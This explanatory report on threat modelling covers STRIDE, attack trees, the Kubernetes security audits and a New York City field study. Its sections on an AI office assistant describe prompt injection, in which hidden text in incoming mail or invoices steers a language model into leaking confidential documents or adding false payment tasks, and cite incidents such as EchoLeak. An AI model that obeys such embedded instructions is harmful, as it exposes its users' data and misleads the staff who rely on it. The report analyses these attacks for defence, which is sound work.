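# Threat modelling for large AI-enabled systems: methods, reassessment and the use of language models

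## What a threat model is, with a small worked example

Threat modelling is the structured search for what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what to do about it. Engineers mostly do it on a software design, while changes are still easy to make. The resulting threat model describes the system, what could go wrong with it and the planned responses, together with the assumptions behind them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines it as the analysis of representations of a system for concerns about security and privacy. Because people analyse a representation, such as a drawing or a description, they will probably miss any part of the system that it omits.

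Much current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack, formerly responsible for threat modelling in Microsoft's security programme, developed between 2006 and 2014. A team answers "What are we working on?" with a description of the system, "What can go wrong?" with a list of threats, "What are we going to do about it?" with decisions, and "Did we do a good job?" with a check on the first three answers. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) gives practical reasons not to reword them. A team that asks what it is building tends to analyse everything, including finished parts that nobody wants to reopen, and asking how to fix a problem rules out accepting it or dropping the feature.

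A threat is a way in which someone or something could make a system cause harm or lose a property such as secrecy. A vulnerability is a specific flaw that lets a threat happen. For example, open permissions on a payroll folder are a vulnerability that allows the threat of a stranger reading the payroll. Risk combines how likely a threat is with how much damage it would do. An assumption is a statement about the system, true or not, that the analysis relies on. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) point out in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* that analysts make assumptions both while drawing the system and while looking for threats. People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues at Microsoft conceded in *Threat Modeling* (2006) that even the word "threat" is open to interpretation.

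### What are we working on?

Suppose a company gives its staff an office assistant. When an employee types a question, a program called the assistant service finds company mail and documents that seem relevant. It sends them, with the question, to a language model, an AI model that takes in text and produces text. The employee then sees the model's answer. The company runs the assistant service, and a supplier runs the model on its own machines.

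The usual picture of such a system is a data flow diagram, a drawing of its processes, data stores and outside parties and of the data that moves between them. Whiteboard sketches and other kinds of diagram also serve, in Shostack's view. By convention a circle stands for a process, two parallel lines for a store, a rectangle for an outside party and a one-way arrow for a flow. The office assistant has two outside parties (the employee and an outside sender, meaning anyone who can send the company mail), two processes (the assistant service and the hosted language model) and two stores (one for mail and documents, one for the log). Seven arrows connect them:

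1. employee to assistant service: the question
2. assistant service to employee: the answer
3. outside sender to mail and documents: incoming mail
4. mail and documents to assistant service: the retrieved text
5. assistant service to language model: the question plus the retrieved text
6. language model to assistant service: the model's reply
7. assistant service to log: a record of the exchange

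Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts that should be trusted to different degrees. In this diagram, the boundary surrounds the company's systems and separates them from the outside sender, the supplier's model, and the employee, who may open only some documents. Five of the seven arrows cross it, and the other two, which carry the retrieved text and the log records, stay inside.

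This diagram breaks two of the rules given by Hernan and colleagues. Nobody can write directly to a store, because a process always does the writing, and every store needs a reader. The diagram leaves out the mail server and whoever reads the log to keep the example small. A real analysis would include both, since a mail server can fail or filter messages and a log reader can leak the log's contents.

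### What can go wrong?

Microsoft's teams used to answer this question by brainstorming. According to *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), brainstorming worked much better with some structure, and STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, provided it. Each kind of threat is the loss of one property that a secure system should have.

| Threat | Property lost | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
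| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger signs in as an employee |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a document that the assistant will quote |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies having asked about salaries |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone at the supplier reads company text sent to the model |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of questions makes the service unusable |
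| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An employee gets answers from documents closed to them |

Not every kind of threat applies to every kind of element. A data store doesn't run at a privilege level, so an attacker can't elevate privilege in it, according to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* If an outside party is a person, an attacker can impersonate them and they can lie about what they did, but the other four categories make little sense. A team can chart which threats apply to each type of element, then use the chart to list the questions it has to answer for every element in the system.

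| Element type | S | T | R | I | D | E | Number in the assistant | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | x | | x | | | | 2 | 4 |
| Process | x | x | x | x | x | x | 2 | 12 |
| Data store | | x | logs only | x | x | | 2 | 7 |
| Data flow | | x | | x | x | | 7 | 21 |
| Total | | | | | | | 13 | 44 |

Published charts differ on the "logs only" cell. The 2006 chart by Hernan and colleagues does not list repudiation as a threat to stores, which would make the total 43. The chart in Shostack's 2014 textbook, which the engineering college Rose-Hulman reproduces in a handout, has a question mark in that cell. The argument for counting it is that logs are the usual evidence against a false denial, so anyone who plans to deny something has a reason to attack the log, for instance by flooding it with entries.

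Most of the forty-four questions about these thirteen elements won't reveal a meaningful threat. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* gives the example of a tiny diagram with at least 18 threats, many or most of them not meaningful, and says the real work is judging each one. For example, spoofing the outside sender changes little if the assistant gives no extra weight to mail from known senders. If it does, the forgery matters, and the team has found an assumption to write down. The chart can also miss threats. Hernan and colleagues admit that parts which are each safe from a threat may not be safe from it once joined, and that threats often appear only when systems are combined.

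One of the 44 questions, on elevation of privilege against the language model, reveals the most serious threat in the example. An outsider sends an otherwise ordinary mail containing a sentence that tells the assistant to look up something confidential and put it in its answer in a form that will leave the company. When an employee later asks about a related matter, the service retrieves the mail along with other material, and the model acts on the sentence. This is prompt injection, in which a language model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. The sender, who was entitled only to send mail, can now direct a program that has an employee's reading rights. An analyst could equally classify the threat as tampering or information disclosure, and Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying too much about such labels.

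On the diagram, the hostile mail crosses the trust boundary once, when it enters the store. It then sits among the company's own documents and reaches the assistant along an arrow that crosses no boundary. Hernan and colleagues discuss this kind of arrow, which a strict theorist would ignore but a practitioner would not, and they give more attention to the more exposed arrows. For the office assistant, that rule would wrongly put the retrieved text near the bottom of the list, because the store mixes text from people the company trusts with text from people it does not. The diagram does not show this mixture because it draws a single dotted line around the company's systems.

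In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C explains why a model would obey a stranger's mail by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. David C is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which withholds the surname. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can stop this completely by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including the company's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's mail. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

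Researchers have found flaws that exposed Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant much like the one in the example, to this threat. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes one that let a single crafted email extract company data without a click from anyone. Microsoft had fixed it by June 2025. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to do the same thing to the same product. Microsoft has patched those too, and the researchers know of no affected customers, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Criminals are also trying the general idea. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign whose emails carried hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. Barracuda gave no figure for the size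 of the campaign.

### An attack tree for the same threat

An attack tree starts from what an attacker wants and works down to ways of getting it, whereas STRIDE starts from the parts of a system. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) put the attacker's goal at the root and joined the steps below it with OR nodes, where any one branch is enough, and AND nodes, where the attacker needs every branch. The textbook chapter *Attack Trees* (2014) recommends trees both for finding threats and for organising threats found by other means, and the second use fits here.

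The programmer Simon Willison (2025) supplied the top of the tree in a comment on EchoLeak. Data theft of this kind becomes possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. For the office assistant the tree looks like this:

- Goal: an outside sender learns the content of a confidential document (AND)
  - The sender's text steers the model (AND)
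    - The service retrieves the sender's mail to answer a question
    - The model follows text in the mail as an instruction
  - The service can retrieve the confidential document for the same answer
  - The content leaves the company (OR)
    - The answer contains a link to an outside address, and the employee clicks it
    - The employee's screen contacts an outside address by itself while showing the answer
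    - The employee pastes the answer into a reply to the sender

The diagram's seven arrows include none of the three exits. All three run through the employee, whom the diagram treats as an outside party with no further connections. A team relying on the diagram alone could easily conclude that the assistant cannot send anything out.

Schneier's simplest use of a tree is to mark each leaf possible or impossible and carry the marks upward. Suppose the company removes outside addresses from all answers. The link and the automatic contact become impossible, but pasting is still possible, so the OR node and the goal are too. Suppose instead that the service never combines outside mail with confidential documents in one answer. That makes one branch of the top AND node impossible, so the goal is impossible whatever happens in the other branches.

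Each leaf can also have a cost. An OR node then costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example, an attacker can open a safe by bribing its owner for $20,000. If better pay raises the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threatening the owner is then cheaper than bribing them.

### What are we going to do about it?

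Shostack lists four responses to a risk: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer it. The company could eliminate this risk by keeping outside mail away from the assistant, but much of what employees want to ask about is in emails from customers and suppliers. Insurance could transfer the financial cost of a leak, but the document would still be exposed. Accepting the risk without reducing it is hard to defend after EchoLeak. That leaves mitigation, and the company must decide where to apply it.

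One possible defence is a filter that looks for telltale phrases in incoming mail. Barracuda recommends detecting wording meant to override an assistant's instructions, as one layer among several. David C is warier of blocking known bad content, since an attacker can rephrase a sentence in endless ways. He advises putting most of the effort into safeguards in ordinary program code, which limit what the system can do even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. He also passes on a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would make the office assistant useless, because while reading a customer's letter it could consult nothing that the customer could not. The company might reasonably settle for a weaker version, and the entry in its threat model could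 then read as follows.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Threat | An outside sender uses text in a mail to extract a confidential document through the assistant |
| Vulnerability | The model does not separate instructions from data, and answers can contain outside addresses |
| Response | If the retrieved text includes outside mail, the service leaves out confidential documents; it strips outside addresses from every answer; it logs the full input and output of the model |
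| Assumptions | Confidential documents carry the right label; no text carries over from one answer to the next |
| Accepted risk | Unlabelled documents can still leak if an employee pastes an answer into a reply; hostile text can still make an answer false |

The two safeguards overlap on purpose. Somebody will forget to label a document, and then only the removal of outside addresses will keep it from reaching the sender. The log is there because, as David C observes, an attacker will probably need several attempts, and the early failures may be visible. False answers need a separate tree. In one case Barracuda describes, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add an urgent task changing a vendor's payment details. Neither safeguard would stop that. Barracuda's remedy is to require human approval for payments and vendor changes.

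### What an AI component changes

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The model's behaviour also varies between runs, so a hostile email that fails once may succeed another time, and testing gives a success rate where a test of ordinary code would often give a yes or a no. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 models, the version called Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat. When the attack was inside outside content, as it would be in the office assistant, the average success rate was 3.77%. If each hostile email were an independent attempt at that rate, twenty of them would have a 54% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but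 it shows why a small percentage should not be reassuring.

A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it appears. Willison (2026) notes that 6,000 failed injection attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attempt would fail, and advises against any design in which one success could do irreversible damage. Six thousand failures in a row would put the true success rate below about 1 in 2,000, with 95% confidence, but only for further attempts of the same kind.

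The supplier can also change the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which the share of successful attacks after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. A company using the model would have gained this improvement without doing anything, and a later version could be worse. Microsoft's teams held that the threats to a given design stay the same as long as the design does. The 44 questions for the office assistant do stay the same, but the likelihood behind one of the answers has changed without any change to the diagram, so the model's version belongs among the recorded assumptions.

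How much this matters depends on how the company gets its model. Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes between training a model, running one that somebody else trained, and calling one over a network. The company in the example calls a supplier's model, so it has to consider what each call discloses to the supplier. If it ran its own copy, it could at least choose when to replace the model.

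None of this has replaced the four questions. Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, grants that AI systems have fuzzy boundaries and unpredictable behaviour, but argues that the questions still organise the work because they do not depend on the technology. Dandy writes for Shostack's firm, which sells training in the method, but the office assistant example gives the claim some support, since the questions carried over unchanged and the difficulty was in drawing the trust boundary. Specialists have also written AI-specific threat lists to use alongside STRIDE.

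### Did we do a good job?

Shostack first meant this question as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found threats and filed them as tasks. It has since widened to cover whether the work was effective and efficient. In the Manifesto, the question is whether the job was "good enough", which suits beginners, though Shostack thinks this wording draws attention away from the long term. Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Researchers who compare methods mostly rely on two numbers.

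Recall, which some studies call coverage, is the share of threats on a reference list that an analysis found. Precision is the share of its reported threats that are valid. Suppose experts have agreed on a reference list of ten threats to the office assistant, and an analyst reports eight. Six are on the list, one is a valid threat the experts missed, and one is a mistake. Recall is 6/10, or 0.6, and precision is 7/8, or about 0.88. A marker who accepted only threats on the list would put precision at 6/8, or 0.75, and so penalise the analyst for finding the threat the experts missed.

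Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. An analyst who listed all 44 questions as threats might match all 10 items on the experts' list, for a recall of 1.0 but a precision of 10/44, or 0.23. An analyst who reported only one obvious threat would have a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.1.

Mbaka and Tuma's experiment includes a real case of the first kind. In it, 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, analysed a home monitoring system with STRIDE. Some teams worked element by element, as in the chart above, and the others worked by interaction (a sender, a receiver and what passes between them). Precision was the share of reported threats that were correct. Two of the element-by-element teams each found seven correct threats, but one also reported a single incorrect threat, for a precision of 0.87, while the other reported 63, for a precision of 0.10. Part of the spread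 comes from the marking. At least one team in each group listed many threat categories with no description or no stated assumption, and the markers counted every such entry as incorrect.

Average precision was 0.40 for teams that analysed the system by element and 0.43 for those that analysed it by interaction, which was not a significant difference. By this standard, more than half of the threats a team reported were wrong on average. The teams were made up of students, most of them new to the technique, and had about two hours. Mbaka and Tuma did not count the threats each team missed, so they did not measure recall. Counting missed threats requires a nearly complete reference list, and any threat missing from the list raises the apparent recall of every analyst who also missed it.

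## Dividing Kubernetes into parts that can be analysed

Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across many machines, is far too large to fit on one small diagram as the office assistant did. A company packages each program in a container with the files it needs, and Kubernetes chooses a machine for it, starts it and connects it to other programs. The machines under one installation form a cluster, and the containers run on them in small groups called pods. Kubernetes had about two million lines of code in August 2019 (Webster, 2019, *Captain, we've detected a disturbance in space-time. It's coming from Earth*). That month the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project, released the first security audit of Kubernetes.

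Two security firms, Trail of Bits and Atredis Partners, examined Kubernetes 1.13.4 between March and May 2019 and produced four documents, including a threat model. StackRox (2019) counted 241 pages in total. The audit's organisers explain in Help Net Security's *Kubernetes security matures* that no amount of money or staff time would have made a complete review possible in one go, so they favoured work that would speed up the next audit.

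### Choosing the components

A working group of Kubernetes contributors and the two firms picked eight components for the threat model. CNCF's *Open sourcing the Kubernetes security audit* (2019) lists them. The auditors' notes on each component are in *sig-security*, the repository of the Kubernetes security group. In these notes, the auditors name the maintainers responsible for most components and rate how sensitive each one's data is.

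| Component | What it does | Maintainers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| kube-apiserver (the API server) | Receives and checks requests to read or change the cluster | API machinery group | Critical |
| etcd | Stores the cluster's state, including its secrets | Outside project, under the API machinery group | Critical |
| kube-scheduler | Picks a machine for each new pod | Scheduling group | Moderate |
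| kube-controller-manager | Keeps the cluster in the state that users asked for | None named | None given |
| cloud-controller-manager | Makes matching changes at the cloud provider | None named | None given |
| kubelet | Starts and monitors the pods on one machine | Node group | High |
| kube-proxy | Sets a machine's network rules so that traffic reaches the right pod | Network group | Medium |
| Container runtime | Runs the containers themselves | Node group | High |

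The working group's request for proposals excluded bugs inside container runtimes, network plug-ins and cloud providers' own services, but included flaws in how Kubernetes uses them. An audit that covered only the project's own code would have missed the finding examined below.

### Trust zones and the top-level diagram

A trust zone is the area inside a trust boundary, together with the controls and policies that apply there. Tonic, Edwards and their colleagues at Trail of Bits derived the zones from data flows (*Piloting Around the Rocks*, 2019). For each component, they traced what communicates with it, over which protocols, and what logic controls the traffic in each direction. They then judged how critical each zone was by considering whether other parts would fail if its traffic stopped, what an attacker would gain by taking it over, and whether it matters which other components share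 its machine.

This produced six zones: the internet, the API server, etcd, the control components (the scheduler and the two controller managers), the worker components on each machine, and the containers. The top-level diagram shows 14 people, programs and stores, with 15 flows between them, nine of which begin or end at the API server. It has only 29 elements, compared with 13 for the office assistant, although Kubernetes has two million lines of code. The diagram stays small because it leaves out a lot of detail. For example, the two controller managers share one circle, and the container runtime appears only in the label on an arrow.

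### Interviewing the maintainers

The detail went into a separate set of notes for each component, which the auditors filled in while talking to its maintainers. Their template begins with how the component works, what protocols it uses, and where it keeps its most sensitive data. It then goes through six families of security controls:

- networking
- cryptography
- secrets management, meaning the handling of passwords and keys
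- authentication, which establishes who is making a request
- authorisation, which establishes what they may do
- multi-tenancy isolation, which keeps apart the users who share a cluster

For each family, the template has seven questions, including what an attacker with access to the component could do, what the simplest attack would be, and what happens if the component stops working. Eight components, six families and seven questions make 336 combinations, but the auditors did not have to answer them all. The template lets them skip a family that does not apply (the scheduler's entry for cryptography is just "None"), and describes its questions as a way to keep a meeting on track.

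The auditors marked possible findings in the notes as they came up. Because they assessed every component against the same six families, they could see when a weakness recurred. The scheduler's notes, for example, record the "same HTTP server finding as all other components". The auditors combined these into one finding in the threat model, that most components accept unencrypted connections. The threat model has 17 findings, mostly about design, and a separate review of the source code has 37, mostly about implementation. Packt Hub's *CNCF-led open source Kubernetes security audit reveals 37 flaws in Kubernetes cluster* breaks the 37 down into five of high severity, 17 medium, eight low and seven informational.

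### A threat between the API server and the network plug-in

The threat model's first finding, TM01, concerns network policies, the rules that determine which pods may connect to each other. For example, a company that runs its website in one pod and its customer database in another could use a network policy to let only the website reach the database.

1. An administrator writes a policy to that effect and sends it to the API server.
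2. The API server checks that the administrator may create policies and that this one is well formed, and stores it in etcd.
3. The network plug-in, a program from another supplier that carries traffic between pods, should now block every other connection to the database.
4. Kubernetes does not require plug-ins to enforce policies, and this one doesn't. It goes on delivering all traffic.
5. Nobody gets a warning. The policy is there when the administrator looks for it, and an attacker who has taken over some third pod can connect to the database.

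The threat exists because the administrator assumes that some other component will enforce any policy the API server accepts. Analysing either the API server or the plug-in alone would not reveal it, since the API server correctly checks the administrator's rights and stores a valid policy, while the plug-in moves packets correctly and is not required to filter them. A team working from the top-level diagram could also miss the threat, because that diagram has no circle for the plug-in.

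The threat model's first recommendation, as Small and Beale present it for the working group in *The Devil in the Details*, is the general remedy of warning users who configure a control that will not take effect. Pod security policies, which limited what a pod could do on its machine, could also fail silently.

### What each team leaves to another

Dividing Kubernetes into components gave each meeting a subject that a few people could cover, and most components had an owner who could correct the auditors. If the scheduler later changes, only the scheduler's notes need revisiting, provided that nothing else relied on the old behaviour.

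Authorisation shows why that proviso is the weak point. According to the notes, the scheduler and the kubelet rely on the API server for it. The notes for etcd and the container runtime record no authorisation. The kube-proxy notes state that kube-proxy handles none, but also list it with the kubelet as the components that do, presumably by mistake. In the API server's notes, the "Authorization" heading has nothing under it, although an earlier passage explains that the server checks every request. These are working notes, so the blank is weak evidence about the audit. But a real gap there would have undermined several components whose notes looked complete.

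Teams can also use the same word, such as "tenant", for different things. In the scheduler's notes, a tenant is a user who does not want to trust the others, and tenants are usually separated by namespace, a named section of the cluster. The kubelet's notes count every pod as a separate tenant and describe the kubelet as not really namespace-aware. The API server's maintainers were not comfortable with mutually hostile tenants sharing a cluster at all. In their example, two departments of Pepsi could share a cluster, but Coke and Pepsi could not.

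A third problem is that findings that seem minor in each part can add up. The notes for the scheduler, etcd and the container runtime each record credentials or certificates on the command line, where anyone with access to the machine may be able to read them. An attacker who has broken into one machine could use these to reach the rest of the cluster. Small and Beale therefore recommend, for the system as a whole, preventing the compromise of one machine from spreading to all the others.

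Tonic and Edwards recommend bringing the parts back together in a second round of meetings. The analysts show the team in charge of each zone the whole data flow diagram, the zone definitions and the criticality ratings, and write down every point where the team's knowledge differs from their own. They then check each assumption against the code, and discuss fixes with all the teams, since a fix in one zone can be a flaw in another. A shared list of assumptions drawn from the 2019 notes and findings might begin like this:

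| Assumption | Who relies on it | Who must make it true | Position in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has passed an authorisation check | Scheduler, kubelet, etcd | API server | One or more authorisers check each request |
| Only the API server can reach etcd | etcd, where access amounts to control of the cluster | Whoever installs the cluster | The two do not check each other's certificates by default |
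| Something enforces every stored network policy | The administrator | Network plug-in | Optional, with no warning |
| All components separate tenants in the same way | Anyone who shares a cluster | Scheduling and node groups | One uses namespaces, the other pods |

The third column is the most useful because it has entries for the network plug-in and the person installing the cluster, although none of the eight components belongs to either.

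### What the next audit found

*Kubernetes 1.24 Security Audit* (Smart, Turnbull and colleagues, 2023) reports on the second audit. Nine consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 97 person-days on it in May and June 2022. The audit covered seven of the eight components from the first audit, with a driver that supplies secrets to pods in place of the container runtime. The scope also included everything that had changed since version 1.13.

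They reported 19 findings: six medium, nine low and four informational. The 2019 code review had five of high severity, but a different firm rated those, so the drop is poor evidence that Kubernetes had become safer. Thirteen of the 19 were in the API server and two in the kubelet. The other four belonged to no single component and came from a review of the whole architecture, in which the consultants considered four typical uses of a cluster, from running a company's own applications to executing code for outside customers. All four findings concern access control. One is that a user whom the API server forbids to read a secret may still be able to get it by starting a program that has access to it, because separate mechanisms control the two routes.

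The project had meanwhile worked through much of the earlier list. Kubernetes' *Current State* (2022) gives the status of the 37 code findings in October 2022:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Closed | 19 |
| Gone, because the project removed the feature | 1 |
| Partly fixed or in progress | 3 |
| Largely left to users to configure | 1 |
| Closed until more evidence appears | 1 |
| Still to do | 12 |

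Five of the 12 unfinished items needed a formal design proposal, including adding a way to revoke certificates and using standard data formats everywhere. Problems like these are hard to fix inside one component, which may partly explain why they had lasted three years. The other seven were also unfinished, although the project estimated that they needed only moderate effort.

The status list does not cover the 17 findings of the threat model, but Smart and colleagues returned to TM01. Plug-ins still did not have to enforce network policies, and an administrator still could not tell whether a given policy would take effect. They rated the problem low, reasoning that production plug-ins generally support policies. They proposed making every plug-in reject any policy it cannot enforce, which would make plug-ins responsible for the third assumption in the table.

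Pod security policies, which had also failed silently in 2019, were being phased out by 2022. Their replacement needed its own analysis, and the consultants found that its strictest setting stopped pods from running as the root user but not from belonging to root's group.

The consultants also found a new threat between the API server and the kubelet. The API server can forward a user's request to the kubelet on a particular machine, using the address in its record of that machine. If the port in the request matches the kubelet's port on record, the server also attaches its own certificate, which on a typical cluster carries full administrator rights. A user who can edit the record can replace the kubelet's details with the API server's, so that the forwarded request comes back to the API server with the administrator's certificate attached. The consultants tried this from an account that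 could only use the forwarding feature and read and edit machine records, and they obtained the cluster's secrets. They rated the finding medium because an attacker needs those unusual permissions. Forwarding requests and keeping machine records are ordinary functions, and the danger comes from using the record to decide when to attach the certificate.

The security firm Shielder carried out a third audit in 2025, but according to the project's audit roadmap, past audits have not covered all of Kubernetes. The roadmap lists 21 areas with no date, including network plug-ins, which are the other half of TM01.

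### Threat models kept as text files

With many small models, somebody has to keep them all up to date, and a drawing in a PDF is awkward to revise. Trail of Bits wrote the Kubernetes diagram as a short program instead, using pytm, an open-source library for the programming language Python. The author declares the zones, components and flows, and the tool draws the picture. Part of the office assistant would look like this:

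```
company = Boundary("Company systems")
store = Datastore("Mail and documents")
assistant = Server("Assistant service")
store.inBoundary = company
assistant.inBoundary = company
retrieved = Dataflow(store, assistant, "Retrieved text")
```

The Kubernetes file does the same in about a hundred lines, and a three-line script redraws the diagram after a change. The file also records properties of the flows, such as their protocol and whether they are encrypted. Four of the flows out of the API server are labelled as unencrypted HTTP. pytm can compare such properties with a built-in list of threats. Threagile, another open-source tool, works similarly from a structured YAML file, in which the author describes the data, the components, the links between them and the trust boundaries. It applies risk rules and produces diagrams and a report.

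Storing threat models as text files suits a system divided into parts because each team can keep its model beside its code. A developer who adds a connection can update both at once, a reviewer sees the two changes together, and the version history shows when an assumption changed. Some findings can also become automatic tests. After the 2019 audit, Kubernetes developers added a check that blocks new code if it would write secrets to a log, which helped close three of the 37 findings.

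The tools can only analyse what an engineer or a coding agent has entered. The Kubernetes file has no entry for the network plug-in, so no rule applied to it could have produced TM01. The generated diagram can also differ from the file. The file places etcd's zone inside the API server's, but the diagram shows them side by side.

A convenient format also does not ensure that anyone does the updating. The project's folder for the 2022 audit contains no new version of the 2019 file. The security group encourages the teams behind smaller parts of Kubernetes to assess their own parts, using a procedure designed for four to eight people and about six meetings. The team draws a data flow diagram, chooses a scope, lists the threats, and adds the result to the repository as text. The group lists two of these assessments. The one for Cluster API, a tool for creating clusters, is finished. The other,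 for a storage driver, has a heading for each STRIDE category with nothing underneath, and gives March 2023 as the date of its last change.

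## Threat modelling across New York City's government

Few studies have tried to measure whether threat modelling causes attacks to fail, and a list of closed findings, like the one Kubernetes keeps, does not show this. In a field study, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught a threat modelling method to staff of New York City Cyber Command and, after 120 days, examined what the resulting defences had stopped (*The Battle for New York*, USENIX Security 2018).

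Cyber Command, which had 67 staff of its own, defends the computers of 143 city departments and offices, with more than 300,000 employees and nearly 200,000 internet addresses. Before the study it relied mostly on vendors' products that met city and industry guidelines. None of the participants had ever used a threat modelling method in their work, and about half could not name a programme or policy for assessing the city's security. Each participant analysed whatever their own job depended on, whereas the Kubernetes auditors divided their system by component.

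### Centre of gravity analysis

The method comes from nineteenth-century military strategy, in which a centre of gravity is whatever lets a force reach its objective. A defender starts from the purpose of the work and narrows to the one asset that everything else depends on. The table shows the method applied to the work of a security analyst at Cyber Command. The analyst's most important tool was endpoint detection software, which watches workstations for suspicious activity and can block it.

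| Step | Question | The analyst's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What is the work for? | Defending workstations and responding to threats |
| Assets | What does the analyst use to do it? | Network traffic inspectors, endpoint detection software, tools that collect logs |
| Centre of gravity | Which asset do the others depend on? | The endpoint detection software |
| Critical capabilities | What does it do? | Blocks intrusions, sends alerts, answers queries, quarantines infected machines |
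| Critical requirements | What does it use to block intrusions? | Up-to-date threat signatures, and a copy of the software on each workstation |
| Critical vulnerabilities | What would stop a requirement from working? | Corrupted signatures, or a workstation that cannot run the software |
| Threat capabilities | What could take advantage of corrupted signatures? | Someone who can tamper with the updates |
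| Threat requirements | What would that person need? | Physical or remote access to the update mechanism |
| Defence plan | What would prevent it? | Checking the integrity of each vendor update before applying it |

This is only one branch of the analysis, and a complete analysis repeats the lower steps for every capability and every requirement. A critical vulnerability is any condition in which a requirement falls too low for the centre of gravity to do its job, so a power cut can qualify as well as a flaw in a program. A typing mistake can also qualify, because analysts using this method do not distinguish between a foreign intelligence service, a dishonest employee and a badly trained one.

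Following the analyst's proposal, Cyber Command's technicians began checking every software and signature update from vendors. The NotPetya malware had spread through this kind of vendor update in 2017.

### Two hours of training

Of 28 volunteers, 25 finished the study, and these made up 37% of the agency. Eighteen were technicians, and the rest worked in leadership, policy or support. Each took a 60-minute class, where the instructor applied the method to the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* (the centre of gravity is the Death Star) and the group then tried it on an imaginary online shop. Participants then analysed their own jobs in 60-minute individual sessions. The instructor sat with them and repeated back what they had said, but added no ideas. Participants took 37 minutes on average to get from objective to defence plan.

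The researchers surveyed participants before the class, just after the individual session and 30 days later. At 120 days they examined incident reports and system logs.

Two senior leaders of the agency, who had taken the training themselves, thought 24 of the 25 defence plans would probably address the threats, though they rated eight of these only "somewhat likely" to do so. Sixteen plans had enough detail to carry out. One of the others had three items, the last of which was "Better roll back procedures." The researchers found no sign that experience or education affected how accurately people identified their centre of gravity, but 25 people are too few to settle this. The estimate for a graduate degree is compatible with anything from a large decrease in the odds of identifying it accurately to a hundredfold increase.

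### What the agency adopted, and what it stopped

The 25 plans contained 147 proposed defences. Participants said that 33% were new, 31% would improve something that already existed and 36% were already in place. In their introduction, Stevens and colleagues describe 64% as new to the agency, which overstates the share by counting the improvements as new.

After 30 days, 21 participants had put at least one of their defences into effect, and 20 were using ideas from the method in their daily work. After 120 days the agency had acted in eight areas:

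- testing backup servers
- securing user accounts
- protecting network equipment from physical access
- inviting outsiders to look for flaws
- monitoring more machines
- isolating old systems
- checking updates for corruption
- requiring a second person to approve changes to access rules

The researchers counted people and areas, so the share of the 147 defences in use at either date is unknown. Progress was also uneven. The agency was still "working with" other public bodies and companies on physical access, for instance. Three of the eight areas produced data.

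| Defence | Extent | What the agency recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A second login step besides the password | 80 accounts in one part of the network | Attempts to hijack five privileged accounts failed at that step |
| Endpoint detection software | 1,331 machines that nobody had monitored | 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical and 135 of high severity |
| A bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws | A 24-hour trial with 17 researchers | Three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server, since fixed |

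The login figures are the most persuasive evidence. The researchers attributed all but 18 of the 3,749 failed logins in the period to employees who had forgotten their passwords. Someone in a foreign country had tried to get into seven privileged accounts. The existing password lockout stopped two of these attempts. The other five reached the second login step, which an attacker normally reaches only with the right password. That part of the network had no second step before the study.

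The 541 intrusion attempts are weaker evidence, despite the larger number. Some may have come from machines that were infected before the software was installed. The agency's lead engineer for the software believed that all 541 could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but nearly two thirds were below high severity. Nobody had been monitoring those machines before, so there is also no earlier figure for comparison.

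### How much credit threat modelling deserves

Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2019) titled a follow-up article *Applied Digital Threat Modeling: It Works*. The defences did work. The agency installed them in places that had no such protection, so it is hard to see what else could have caught those intrusions or stopped those five logins. But nobody can observe how many of the same defences the agency would have installed that autumn without the training. The researchers had no control group because they were working inside an agency that had to keep defending the city.

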